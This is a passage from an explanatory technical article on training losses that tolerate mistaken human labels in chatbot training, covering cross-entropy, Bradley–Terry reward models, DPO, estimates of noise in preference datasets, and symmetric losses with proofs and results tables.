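# Choosing training losses that tolerate mistaken human feedback

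## What does it mean for a model to absorb its supervisor's mistakes?

In supervised learning, a model learns from examples that someone has already labelled. For instance, a radiologist marks scans as healthy or diseased, or a contractor picks the better of two chatbot replies. Software then adjusts the model's parameters until its outputs agree with those labels. Some of the labels are wrong, and nothing in the data shows which ones, so the model can learn the mistakes along with the task. Researchers call incorrect labels in the training data label noise. The noise rate, written ε, is the fraction of labels that are incorrect.

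Developers of chatbots depend heavily on human judgement, since no program can check whether an answer is helpful or tactful. In a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, and developers fit a scoring model to the comparisons and then train the chatbot to produce answers with high scores. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) describes two possible results when a model is more capable than its supervisor. The model may imitate the supervisor, errors included, because training rewards imitation. Or the labels may only draw out knowledge the model already has, in which case it can outperform the supervisor. The outcome depends on the data, the model and partly on the loss function, the formula that turns a disagreement between output and label into a penalty.

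### From a judgement to a training signal

Suppose a rater marks a chatbot's answer "correct" or "incorrect", and the dataset stores this as a label y of 1 or 0. Given the same answer, a model outputs a probability p that it is correct. The standard loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the label. If p = 0.8, the loss is −log 0.8, about 0.22, when the label is "correct" and −log 0.2, about 1.61, when it is "incorrect".

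Training lowers this loss by gradient descent, which computes how the loss would change with each parameter and moves every parameter a small step in the direction that reduces it. The model obtains p by mapping a raw score to the range from 0 to 1, and the slope of cross-entropy with respect to that score is p − y. Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020) derived the same expression for deep networks with many classes in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, and pointed out that a wrong label affects the gradient only through this difference.

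In the example, a label of "correct" pushes the score up with a strength, or gradient weight, of 0.2, and a label of "incorrect" pushes it down with a weight of 0.8. If the answer is correct, one wrong label pushes four times as hard as one right label, and this ratio grows as the model improves.

The risk is the average loss over the whole distribution of examples. Developers can only minimise the average loss over their finite sample, and the gap between these two averages causes much of the trouble with noise.

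### From a comparison to a training signal

People often find it easier to compare two answers than to write a good one or to give one an absolute grade. To learn from comparisons, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every answer a hidden reward r and makes the chance of preferring one answer a logistic function of the difference:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

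Equal rewards give a chance of one half, and a difference of 2 gives about 88%. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, only differences count: adding the same constant to every reward changes nothing. A reward model is a network that outputs r for a given answer, usually a language model with one extra layer that produces a single number. Its loss is cross-entropy again:

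loss = −log σ(margin), where the margin is the reward of the answer labelled better minus the reward of the other.

The gradient weight is σ(−margin). The weight is 0.12 when the reward model ranks the pair as the rater did by a margin of 2, and 0.88 when it ranks the pair the other way by the same margin. Minimising this loss fits the predicted chance of each preference to how often people expressed it. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) states formally that the loss is equivalent to the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far one distribution is from another) between the human labels and the model's prediction.

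Direct preference optimization (DPO) dispenses with the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the usual aim of RLHF, which is to raise the expected reward while keeping the language model π close to a reference model π_ref, the model from which training began. A number β sets the price of moving away. The best solution for a prompt x has a known form:

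π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives r = β log(π/π_ref) + β log Z(x). The second term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels in the difference that the Bradley–Terry model uses. What remains is a reward implicit in the language model itself, β log(π/π_ref). Putting it into the reward-model loss yields the DPO loss:

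loss = −log σ( β log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] ),

with y_w the answer labelled better and y_l the other. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, treat both methods as one problem of binary classification: the input is a pair of answers, the label records which one won, and the score is the difference in reward. This is why research on mislabelled photographs bears on the training of chatbots.

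### Kinds of mistake, and disagreement that is no mistake

How much a choice of loss can achieve depends on how the wrong labels arise.

| Kind | Definition | Example from rating chatbot answers |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | Every label has the same chance of being wrong, and wrong labels spread evenly over the other classes | A rater's finger slips on one answer in twenty, whatever the answer |
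| Class-dependent noise | The chance of a wrong label depends only on the correct class | Raters pass 20% of incorrect answers but reject only 5% of correct ones |
| Instance-dependent noise | The chance of a wrong label depends on the example itself | Raters misjudge a long proof more often than the name of a capital city |
| Consistent error | The supervisor errs in a predictable pattern | A rater always prefers the longer answer |

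Uniform noise is a special case of class-dependent noise, and both are special cases of instance-dependent noise. A consistent error is also instance-dependent, but it can make the wrong label the usual one for a whole recognisable group of answers. Nishimori and colleagues give the example of an annotator who always favours one particular model's output, whatever its quality.

Theory has mostly dealt with the kinds of error in the first two rows of the table, although people mostly make the kinds in the last two. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, paid online workers to label the small photographs in two standard image collections, and found that the errors depended on what each picture looked like as well as on its class. Burns and colleagues describe the errors of weak supervisor models as instance-dependent and much harder to handle than uniform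 noise. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) lists cognitive errors and social biases among the causes of noise in preference data.

Two raters can also disagree without either being wrong. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes human label variation, where the reasons for a label are valid, from annotation error, where they are not. Four annotators labelled pairs of sentences by whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither, and explained their choices. At least a month later they judged all the explanations, including their own. A label counted as an error if nobody who had given it still stood by their explanation. In one pair, newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents according to the first sentence, and can cost as much as $5 according to the second. Two annotators answered "neither"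 and kept to it. One answered "contradicts" and later withdrew it, so that label counted as an error, although two colleagues found the explanation sound. The border between error and variation therefore stays somewhat uncertain even with this procedure.

Most disagreement between raters of chatbot answers appears to come from differences in preference rather than mistakes. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) traced over 75% of disagreements in two preference datasets to matters such as length, complexity and unclear prompts. Standard reward models still predicted about as decisive a winner when raters were divided as when they agreed. A loss that discounts minority labels as mistakes could make this worse. If 30% of readers really prefer the shorter answer, the correct prediction is a 0.7 probability that a reader prefers the longer one.

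### When 30% of the labels are flipped

Now take a type of question on which the labels really are wrong at random. Every answer in the group is correct, but raters flip the label on 30% of them. A model that gives probability p to "correct" has the risk

R(p) = −0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p).

The slope of the risk is zero where 0.7/p = 0.3/(1 − p), which gives p = 0.7, so with unlimited data, training with cross-entropy converges to p = 0.7. With clean labels, the best p would have been 1. A model that outputs 0.99 is much closer to the truth, but its risk is 1.39, compared with 0.61 at p = 0.7.

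*Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson, 2015) gives the general rule for two classes. If each label is flipped at random with probability ε, a true probability of η becomes (1 − 2ε)η + ε. This moves every probability towards one half, but none crosses it as long as ε is below one half, so the correct label remains the most probable. More noise is tolerable with more classes. If there are K classes and wrong labels are spread evenly over the other K − 1, the correct label remains the most frequent up to a noise rate of (K − 1)/K, or 75% for four classes.

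Random label flips can therefore leave a model's top choice unchanged while distorting the probability it assigns to that choice. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so a model that assigns 0.7 probability to answers that are always correct is underconfident. Olmin and Lindsten (2022), in *Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels*, proved that random flips cause this loss of calibration in general. In their example with a small network, flipping labels with probability 0.2 barely changed accuracy on clean test data (0.984 against 0.992) but made the predictions visibly less certain.

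The difference matters in practice for language models because chatbots often sample an answer from their probabilities instead of taking the most probable one. If a model were trained by cross-entropy on written answers and 30% of them were wrong, it would give a wrong answer about 30% of the time. Rafailov and colleagues similarly argue that a language model should know about a misconception held by half the population, but should not assert it in half of its replies.

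### Why random noise still does harm

The calculation depends on four assumptions, each of which can fail: the data is unlimited, the model can output any probability for any input, the user needs only the top choice, and the flips follow no pattern.

With finite data, a flexible network can fit its training set better than by predicting 0.7 everywhere, because it can learn which particular examples are mislabelled and reproduce their wrong labels. Liu and colleagues trained an image classifier with cross-entropy after flipping 40% of the labels at random. At first the network predicted the true class even for many of the mislabelled pictures, but later it memorised the wrong labels. They attribute this change to the gradient weight p − y. Early in training, all examples contribute about equally to the gradient, so the correctly labelled majority determines its direction. Once the network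 fits those examples, their contribution shrinks and the mislabelled examples dominate the gradient.

A model can memorise wrong labels and still learn the correct rule. Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, trained small language models on four-digit addition with 5% of the answers wrong. By step 4,000 the model gave the right sum for nearly all the corrupted examples, though it had never been shown the correct answers to them. After step 5,000 it began to return the wrong answers from its training data, but it still added new numbers almost perfectly. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence*, trained networks on arithmetic with remainders, with 80% of the labels wrong. The networks' outputs were badly corrupted, but they had still learned the correct rule, since keeping only the dominant frequency in each neuron's weights brought test accuracy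 close to perfect. The networks also fitted wrong labels slightly before clean ones, the reverse of the usual order, so stopping training early does not always help.

The damage is easier to see outside such controlled tasks. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) reports results for models fine-tuned on sentiment classification with some of the labels flipped. A small model, Qwen2-0.5B, fell from 94% accuracy to 82% at a noise rate of 30% and to 58% at 40%, even though most labels were still correct. The larger Llama-2 7B lost no accuracy at 30% and fell only to 85% at 40%. People who train reward models commonly pass over the data just once to limit overfitting, and *RLBFF* (2025) cites the known tendency of Bradley–Terry models to overfit with more passes.

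A model with too little flexibility cannot settle at 0.7 for each type of question separately, because raising its score for one type changes the score for others. Flipped labels add the most loss where the model is most confident, so it may fit some uncertain examples worse to reduce that loss. Philip Long and Rocco Servedio proved in 2010 that for any noise rate between zero and one half, there is a dataset that a straight line separates perfectly when the labels are clean, but on which a linear model trained with the flipped labels does no better than guessing. *The perils of being unhinged* (2021) restates the theorem, which covers all convex potentials, a family of losses that includes the logistic loss used in reward models. The theorem describes a worst case, and van Rooyen and colleagues show that the difficulty disappears for a model without restrictions. But a model with limited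 capacity can go wrong even without any noise. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) constructs a case in which DPO makes a worse answer more likely and a better one less likely, even with perfect optimisation and unlimited comparisons drawn from a true Bradley–Terry model. Whether this happens depends on how often each pair was compared.

The size of the scores matters as well as their order, because the second stage of RLHF uses both. Suppose people truly prefer answer A to answer B 90% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of 2.20. Randomly flipping 30% of the labels lowers the 90% to 66% and the reward difference to 0.66. With β = 0.5, the formula for the best policy multiplies the odds of A over B by 81 under the correct rewards, but by less than 4 under the noisy ones. So if raters are careless about medicine and careful about cooking, the chatbot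 improves less in medicine. Nishimori and colleagues prove that a reward with the right order is enough for the trained model to beat its reference model, which is a weaker result than matching the model that correct rewards would produce.

Systematic errors do not average out. If raters always mislabel legal questions, which make up 30% of the data, and label everything else correctly, the overall noise rate is still 30%. But a flexible model now learns to be wrong about law and right elsewhere, with full confidence in both. Its risk on these labels is zero, compared with 0.61 when the errors are random. More data of the same kind only reinforces the error, because the training loss is lowest for a model that copies its supervisor perfectly.

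Lim, Larson and Leach (2024), in *Robust Testing for Deep Learning using Human Label Noise*, observed a milder form of this in real annotations. They trained 1,500 image classifiers, each with part of the data left out, and looked for wrong labels that the networks predicted even for pictures they had not been trained on. Such labels were more common among human errors than among artificial label flips made at the same rates between classes. They formed tight clusters, such as a group of similar-looking deer that people had labelled as horses. The networks had learned the annotators' mistake as a rule and applied it to new pictures, rather than memorising the wrong labels one by one.

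A loss that tolerates mistaken feedback therefore has to meet two requirements. Its risk must have the same best solution under noisy labels as under clean ones, so that in the example with 30% flips the minimum stays at 1 instead of moving to 0.7. Training on a finite dataset must also reach that solution and stay there. Olmin and Lindsten describe training as a path that first approaches the minimum of the risk and then drifts away as the model overfits. A loss that meets the first requirement corrects the minimum that the path approaches, but in their experiments models trained with such losses still overfitted to the wrong labels.

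## How often is human feedback wrong, and how much does it hurt?

The benefit of a tolerant loss depends on how many labels are wrong and how much those errors harm the trained model. Nobody can count the errors in a preference dataset without a complete set of correct labels, so researchers measure how often the labels disagree with a reference, such as an expert, a second rater or a stronger model. Published disagreement rates for popular datasets range from 1% to 48%, partly because studies use different references and methods.

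### The usual estimate of 20 to 40%

In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) collected error rates from earlier work and concluded that 20 to 40% of the preference pairs used in training are noisy. A pair is noisy if its label disagrees with the ground truth, such as a domain expert's choice. Their figure for human raters, 19 to 37%, comes from a 2023 study of crowd workers by Zheng and colleagues.

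Most of the other entries in their table are for machines, with rates of 15 to 41% for AI judges and 21 to 37% for reward models. These rates measure how often the machine's choice differed from a reference label, which in such datasets usually comes from a human. When an AI judge disagrees with a human label, either could be wrong.

Later work has nevertheless repeated the range as a fact about datasets. *RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites it to support the claim that 20% to 40% of pairs in modern datasets may often be "corrupted or inconsistent".

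### Raters compared with each other and with themselves

For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts from a pool of 16 independently judged each of 5,651 comparisons. On average, two experts judging the same comparison agreed 71.4% of the time. They agreed most on law and science, and least on the arts and daily life.

When two raters disagree on 29% of pairs, the share of wrong labels can be lower than 29%. If the raters err independently, each with probability ε, they disagree when exactly one of them errs, which has probability 2ε(1 − ε). Setting this equal to 28.6% gives an ε of about 17%. A majority vote of three such raters would be wrong on only about 8% of pairs. The paper treats 71.4% as a practical upper bound for models trained on these labels, but on the same assumption, a model that was always right would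 agree with a single expert 83% of the time.

The calculation fails if raters make the same mistake, because they still agree with each other. *TaP* (2025) reports agreement of nearly 80% among human annotators on 300 samples, and above 90% among language models. The models may be more accurate than the people, or they may make the same mistakes as each other, and we can't tell which from agreement alone.

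It also fails if there is no single correct answer. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), mental-health experts rated AI answers, and the intraclass correlation for boundaries was 0.087, meaning that only roughly 9% of the variation in ratings came from differences between the answers. The experts disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. The paper attributes the low agreement largely to the different frameworks experts bring to the task.

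Another check is to compare raters with themselves. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that some annotators have no settled opinion to report. They cite a 1964 survey study in which people asked the same political question months apart gave essentially random answers. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators from their own data, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and the mean rating moved by 13 points on a 100-point scale. The inconsistency leaned in one direction, so it would not average out.

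Unreliable labels may also come disproportionately from a few people. Cao and colleagues estimated a reliability score for each of the 227 annotators in the MultiPref dataset. They found that most annotators were reliable, and their method discounted the labels of a smaller group.

### One dataset, four estimates

HH-RLHF is a public dataset with 160,800 training comparisons in which people judged chatbot answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. Several groups have used models to look for errors in it. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (Song, Watson and colleagues, 2026) had Gemini 3.1 Pro check randomly chosen pairs, each beside a similar pair that seemed to contradict it. *RLTHF* (2025) flipped every label that differed from a trained model's prediction. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used Cleanlab, a program that flags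 labels that conflict with a model's predictions.

| How the labels were checked | Share in doubt |
|---|---|
| AI judges chose between the answers (earlier results listed by Gao and colleagues) | 28–30% |
| A trained model preferred the other answer (*RLTHF*) | 25% |
| Cleanlab flagged the label (Pan and colleagues) | 39% |
| Gemini found the label at fault (Song and colleagues) | 15% of training pairs, 18% of test pairs |

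The 39% is probably too high. Pan and colleagues count 321,600 samples, exactly twice the number of pairs, which suggests that they graded each answer separately as good or bad. If so, a good answer that rightly lost to a better one could be counted as a labeling error. Their estimates for other datasets range from 1.4% for PKU-SafeRLHF to 48% for SHP, with HelpSteer at 3.6%.

In the *RLTHF* experiment, training with DPO on the flipped labels improved the language model more than training on the original ones, and the paper concludes that flipping corrected more labels than it spoiled. If so, more than half of the flipped labels had been wrong, which means that more than 12.5% of the dataset was mislabeled. This is consistent with the 15% that Song and colleagues found.

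That estimate still depends on which model does the judging. When Song and colleagues gave suspicious test pairs to models from three companies, any two models agreed on only 60 to 68% of cases, mainly because some were stricter about calling a label wrong. Gemini confirmed 191 errors, but all three models agreed on only 38.

A language model can check human labels reasonably well on matters of fact. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a test in which several kinds of annotator relabelled a set of human-verified comparisons. Language models under human guidance matched the verified labels more often than people working without AI help, particularly on questions with an objective answer. On matters of taste, a model's disagreement with a rater is weaker evidence that the rater made an error.

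### What noise cost in a controlled experiment

Gao and colleagues also measured how much damage noise does. Their experiment dates from 2024 and used small models, but it varied the noise rate while holding the rest of the training fixed. It had five steps:

1. They trained a "gold" reward model, T5-XXL with 11 billion parameters, on human comparisons. Its ranking then counted as the truth.
2. They fine-tuned a smaller language model, T5-Large with 770 million parameters, either to summarise Reddit posts or to reply helpfully in a dialogue.
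3. The smaller model wrote eight answers to each prompt, which they grouped at random into four pairs.
4. A simulated rater labelled the pairs, with noise rates from 5% to 50%.
5. They trained the smaller model on these labels with DPO and computed its win rate, the share of test prompts on which the gold model scored its answer above one from the model before DPO.

The simulated rater made one of three kinds of mistake:

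- **Random noise** is uniform noise.
- **Stochastic noise** makes the rater choose the better answer with probability σ(Δr/γ), where Δr is the difference in gold reward and a higher γ means more noise. The rater therefore errs more often on close pairs.
- **Gaussian noise** adds a random error to the reward of each answer before the comparison, much as an imperfect reward model would.

Adding ten percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points when the noise rate was below 30%, but by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%. The three kinds of noise were about equally harmful at the same rate. At 45% noise, the trained model still beat the model it started from more than half the time, but at 50%, where the labels carry no information, training made it worse.

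The damage accelerates partly because each further increase in noise removes a larger share of the surplus of correct labels. Among 100 labels, correct ones outnumber wrong ones by 80 at a noise rate of 10%, by 60 at 20%, by 40 at 30% and by 20 at 40%. Going from 10% to 20% noise removes a quarter of this surplus, from 30% to 40% removes half, and from 40% to 50% removes all of it. More data can make up for a small surplus, but it takes a lot. A majority vote on a single question needs roughly 13 times as many votes at 40% noise as at 20% to be equally trustworthy.

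All three kinds of noise did similar harm, but this result does not cover every kind of mistake. In each of them, the correct label is still the more likely one for every pair whose rewards differ. The experiment did not include a rater who misjudges a whole category of answers.

Gao and colleagues left the DPO loss unchanged and tried to limit the damage in other ways. They raised β, the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model, and they increased dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. A higher β did not help in general and sometimes hurt, and more dropout clearly hurt.

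Filtering worked better. They computed a confidence for each label from the difference in gold reward and discarded pairs below a threshold. A threshold of 0.8 removed over half the data and still improved the results under stochastic and Gaussian noise, at every noise rate and on both tasks. It did not help with random noise, which affects clear and close pairs equally often. A threshold of 0.99 left too little data. These results are optimistic because the confidence came from the gold reward model, and a developer who had such a model would not need the noisy labels.

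### Later evidence on preference training

In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated this kind of simulation with far larger models. They used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters to label up to 300,000 pairs of answers. They then trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on these labels and used them to pick the best of up to 8,192 answers to each new prompt. The peak gold reward of the chosen answers rose with the square root of the logarithm of the number of labelled pairs.

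They then drew the labels at random from the Bradley–Terry model, which made 33.6% of them differ from the gold ranking. The same curve still fit the results, though slightly less closely. For the smallest reward model, R² (the share of variation that the curve accounts for) fell from 0.992 to 0.951. R² measures only how well the curve fits, not how much the noise reduced reward at a given amount of data.

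The noise in this experiment was also the kind that reward models handle best. The wrong labels fall mostly on pairs of nearly equal quality, and when the rewards differ by 4, the label is wrong less than 2% of the time. The standard loss assumes exactly this pattern. With unlimited data, a sufficiently flexible reward model would recover the correct reward differences despite the 33.6% noise rate, whereas uniform noise would shrink them. A noise rate is therefore a poor guide to the damage unless one also knows which labels are wrong.

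Real errors are harder to study, because someone has to find them first. Song and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B with DPO on the unmodified HH-RLHF dataset, and again after flipping or deleting about 3,900 labels that Gemini had judged wrong. Test accuracy rose from 68.45% to 68.96%, with one full training run for each version. The gain was small, but they had searched only the most suspicious 5% of pairs. If 15% of all labels are wrong, the dataset contains about 24,000 errors, and most of them would have remained.

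After training on the uncorrected data, the model agreed with the labels on 41% of the confirmed errors, compared with 71% of clean pairs. For most of the mislabelled pairs, it had learned from the rest of the data to prefer the other answer.

### Wrong answers in reinforcement learning for reasoning

Developers use a different kind of feedback to train models to solve math problems. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts each problem several times. A program rewards the attempts whose final answer matches a stored one, and training makes those attempts more likely. Noise here usually means the stored answer is wrong. Two papers from 2026 appear to contradict each other about how much these errors matter.

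Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, replaced some of the stored answers with the wrong answer the model gave most often. With up to 30% of the answers replaced, most models did almost as well as with clean data. Qwen models kept improving on mathematics and science with up to 70% of the answers corrupted. But Llama models on those subjects, and Qwen models on graph problems, deteriorated when 50% or more were corrupted.

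Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on math problems whose stored answers were all wrong. The model's accuracy was 8 to 10% lower than with correct answers, and no better than when they rewarded it only for putting its answer in the required format. The drop was smaller when fewer stored answers were wrong, falling to 1.5% when 10% were wrong.

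Both papers used an algorithm called GRPO, which weights each attempt at a problem by comparing its reward with the rewards of the other attempts. It subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose 4 of 16 attempts reach the stored answer. Those four get a weight of +1.73 and the other twelve get −0.58. If the stored answer is wrong, training reinforces four mistakes and discourages any correct solution among the twelve. If no attempt reaches the stored answer, all the weights are zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

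Wrong answers that come from the model itself are therefore especially harmful, since the model is likely to produce them again. Zhu and Kang observed that their model earned much higher rewards on the wrong answers than on correct ones, because it already tended towards them. But Rahman and colleagues also used the model's own mistakes, so this cannot explain why their results look so different. Several other differences can:

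- **The standard of comparison.** Rahman and colleagues call a model tolerant if it keeps improving on its starting point. Zhu and Kang compare it with a model trained on clean data. A model can improve and still end up several points short of where correct answers would have taken it.
- **The correct answers that remain.** With 70% corruption, about 600 of the 2,048 problems that Rahman and colleagues used still had correct answers. They found separately that Qwen models learned about as much mathematics from 8 clean problems as from 2,048. They had also kept only problems that the model solved in some attempts but not all, so each correct answer was likely to teach it something. The main experiment by Zhu and Kang had no correct answers left.
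- **The base model.** Qwen has seen much more mathematics in its earlier training than Llama has. After Rahman and colleagues trained a Llama model on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and then on worked solutions, it too improved with 70% of the answers wrong. This explains the differences among their own models, but not the conflict with Zhu and Kang, who also used a Qwen model specialised in mathematics.
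- **Checks on the data.** Zhu and Kang started from a dataset that an earlier study had described as entirely wrong. In a sample of 20 answers, 8 turned out to be right. Some problems had several valid answers, and the checking program had missed some answers in an unusual format. After a fuller check with GPT-5 Pro, GPT-5 and manual inspection, they removed 16.4% of the data.

The last point matters for any experiment that corrupts answers automatically. If the same share of Rahman and colleagues' "wrong" answers were actually right, their 70% corruption rate would be about 59%. The share in their data could be lower or higher, since they drew their problems from other collections.

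Human errors did at least as much damage as artificial ones. Zhu and Kang checked 600 random examples from BIRD, a dataset in which people had translated questions into database queries, and corrected by hand the 372 (62%) that had mistakes. When they trained five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters, accuracy was 5.7 to 12.1% lower with the original labels than with the corrected ones.

Changes to the algorithm did not make up for the bad data. Zhu and Kang tried five modified versions of GRPO on mathematics data in which half the answers were wrong. None was consistently better than ordinary GRPO, and all remained 3.1 to 7.3% below ordinary GRPO trained on clean data. One of the five corrects the rewards for a known noise rate, but it failed even though they gave it the true rate. The correction assumes that every question is equally likely to have an error, whereas in these datasets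 the likelihood varied from question to question.

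## Which losses have the same best solution with and without random errors?

When raters flip 30% of the labels at random, the best prediction under cross-entropy moves from 1 to 0.7. Under some other losses it stays at 1. Each of these losses, summed over all possible labels, gives the same total for every prediction. Researchers call such a loss symmetric.

### The proof for two classes

Let z be the model's score for an example, with a positive sign if the score agrees with the label and a negative sign if it contradicts it. If a rater flips the label, z changes sign, and the loss changes from loss(z) to loss(−z). Ghosh, Manwani and Sastry (2014), in *Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise*, proved that a loss tolerates any rate of uniform noise below one half if

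loss(z) + loss(−z) = C for every z,

where C is a constant. The proof has three steps:

1. An example keeps its correct label with probability 1 − ε and gets the wrong one with probability ε. Its expected loss is (1 − ε) loss(z) + ε loss(−z).
2. By the condition, loss(−z) equals C − loss(z). Substituting this gives (1 − 2ε) loss(z) + εC.
3. Averaging over all examples gives: noisy risk = (1 − 2ε) × clean risk + εC.

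The term εC is the same for every model, and the factor 1 − 2ε is positive when ε is below one half. A model with a lower clean risk therefore also has a lower noisy risk, so the same model minimises both. At a noise rate of 30%, the differences in risk between models shrink to 40% of their clean size. The result holds for any kind of model, including one too simple to fit the data well. Developers can use such a loss without knowing ε.

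Mean absolute error (MAE) is a symmetric loss. It adds up the absolute differences between the predicted probabilities and the label, with the label written as ones and zeros. If the model gives probability p to "correct", the loss is 2(1 − p) when the label is "correct" and 2p when it is "incorrect", which always add up to 2. In the earlier example of correct answers with 30% of their labels flipped, the risk is

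R(p) = 0.7 × 2(1 − p) + 0.3 × 2p = 1.4 − 0.8p,

which keeps falling until p reaches 1.

### More than two classes

Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, extended the theorem to K classes. The condition is now that the losses for all K labels add up to C. Under uniform noise each wrong label appears with probability ε/(K − 1), and the losses for the wrong labels add up to C minus the loss for the correct one. The same substitution gives

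noisy risk = (1 − εK/(K − 1)) × clean risk + εC/(K − 1).

The factor in front of the clean risk is positive if ε is below (K − 1)/K, the same limit below which the correct label remains the most frequent.

### Which losses meet the condition?

The table covers eight losses for the two-class case. In the formula for MAE, p is the probability the model assigns to the label.

| Loss | Formula | loss(z) + loss(−z) | Symmetric? |
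|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-one | 1 if z is negative, 0 if z is positive | 1 | Yes |
| Sigmoid | 1/(1 + e^(βz)) | 1 | Yes |
| Ramp | 1 − βz, but never below 0 or above 2 | 2 | Yes |
| Mean absolute error | 2(1 − p) | 2 | Yes |
| Unhinged | 1 − z | 2 | Yes |
| Cross-entropy | log(1 + e^(−z)) | 1.39 at z = 0, 4.04 at z = 4, no upper limit | No |
| Hinge | 1 − z, but never below 0 | 2 for z between −1 and 1, larger outside | No |
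| Squared | (1 − z)² | 2 + 2z² | No |

The zero-one loss counts errors. Gradient descent cannot use it, because its slope is zero almost everywhere. The sigmoid and ramp losses approximate it with a usable slope, and a larger β brings them closer to it. With two classes, MAE is exactly twice the sigmoid loss with β = 1, if the model turns its score into a probability with the sigmoid function.

To be useful, a symmetric loss must also have its minimum at a prediction that favours the more probable label. For example, a loss that is always zero is symmetric, but a model can't learn anything from it.

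In the 2017 paper, Ghosh and colleagues trained small neural networks on six image and text datasets with artificial label noise. The table gives the networks' test accuracy, in percent, on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes).

| Dataset and loss | Clean labels | 30% uniform noise | 60% uniform noise | Class-dependent noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, cross-entropy | 99.4 | 91.4 | 58.9 | 57.8 |
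| MNIST, squared | 99.2 | 98.7 | 97.7 | 85.1 |
| MNIST, MAE | 99.2 | 98.9 | 98.0 | 97.1 |
| CIFAR-10, cross-entropy | 78.1 | 56.0 | 30.8 | 49.0 |
| CIFAR-10, squared | 80.7 | 70.3 | 52.6 | 62.5 |
| CIFAR-10, MAE | 78.1 | 70.1 | 53.3 | 61.4 |

At 60% noise, MAE's accuracy fell by about one percentage point on the digits, close to what the theorem predicts. It fell by 25 points on the photographs, although the noise had not changed MAE's best solution.

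The squared loss did nearly as well as MAE under uniform noise, even though it is not symmetric. Ghosh and colleagues attribute this to the loss being bounded. When it is applied to predicted probabilities, its sum over all K labels stays between K − 1 and 2K − 2, while the sum for cross-entropy has no upper limit.

For linear models, van Rooyen and colleagues explain that the weights that minimise the squared loss are the average of label times input, multiplied by a matrix that depends only on the inputs. Random flips multiply that average by 1 − 2ε, so every score shrinks but keeps its sign.

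Symmetry is therefore sufficient for tolerance but not always necessary. It becomes necessary if the noisy risk must rank all possible models in the same order as the clean risk, including models that choose their scores partly at random. Van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015) state this as a theorem in *An Average Classification Algorithm*. The proof in their companion paper on the unhinged loss uses the result from expected utility theory that two scales that rank all lotteries in the same order can differ only in their unit and zero point.

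### Why the usual convex losses fail

A loss is convex if its graph never rises above the line segment between any two of its points. Convex losses are popular because gradient descent on a linear model can't get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the global one. Cross-entropy, hinge and squared loss are convex functions of the score, but the sigmoid and ramp losses are not.

The theorem by Long and Servedio mentioned earlier, about linear models that do no better than guessing, covers every convex potential. This is a smooth convex loss that never rises as z grows, slopes downwards at z = 0 and approaches zero for large z. Long and Servedio (2009), in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*, proved it with a dataset of only four examples. All four belong to the positive class, and each has two features. A linear model with weights a and b gives them these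 scores:

- The "large margin" example has features (1, 0) and gets the score a.
- Two identical "penalizers" have features (γ, −γ) and get the score γ(a − b).
- The "puller" has features (γ, 5γ) and gets the score γ(a + 5b).

Here γ is a small positive number. The weights a = 1 and b = 0 classify all four examples correctly, and with clean labels a convex potential leads to a correct classifier.

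Now suppose that γ = 0.05, the loss is cross-entropy and raters flip 30% of the labels. The loss on the flipped copies of the large-margin example becomes very large as a grows, so training keeps a at about 1. The other three examples have tiny features, so only a larger b can change their scores much. Raising b lifts the puller's score five times as fast as it lowers each penalizer's score, so at first the risk falls. The risk reaches its minimum at about a = 0.97 and b = 1.70, where each penalizer has a score of −0.04. The model therefore gets both penalizers wrong, which is half of the data, even though each example's label is still correct 70% of the time.

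Long and Servedio describe this as a forced choice between many errors that each add a little loss and a few that each add a lot. Neither stopping training early nor limiting the sum of the absolute weights helps.

### The only convex loss that is symmetric

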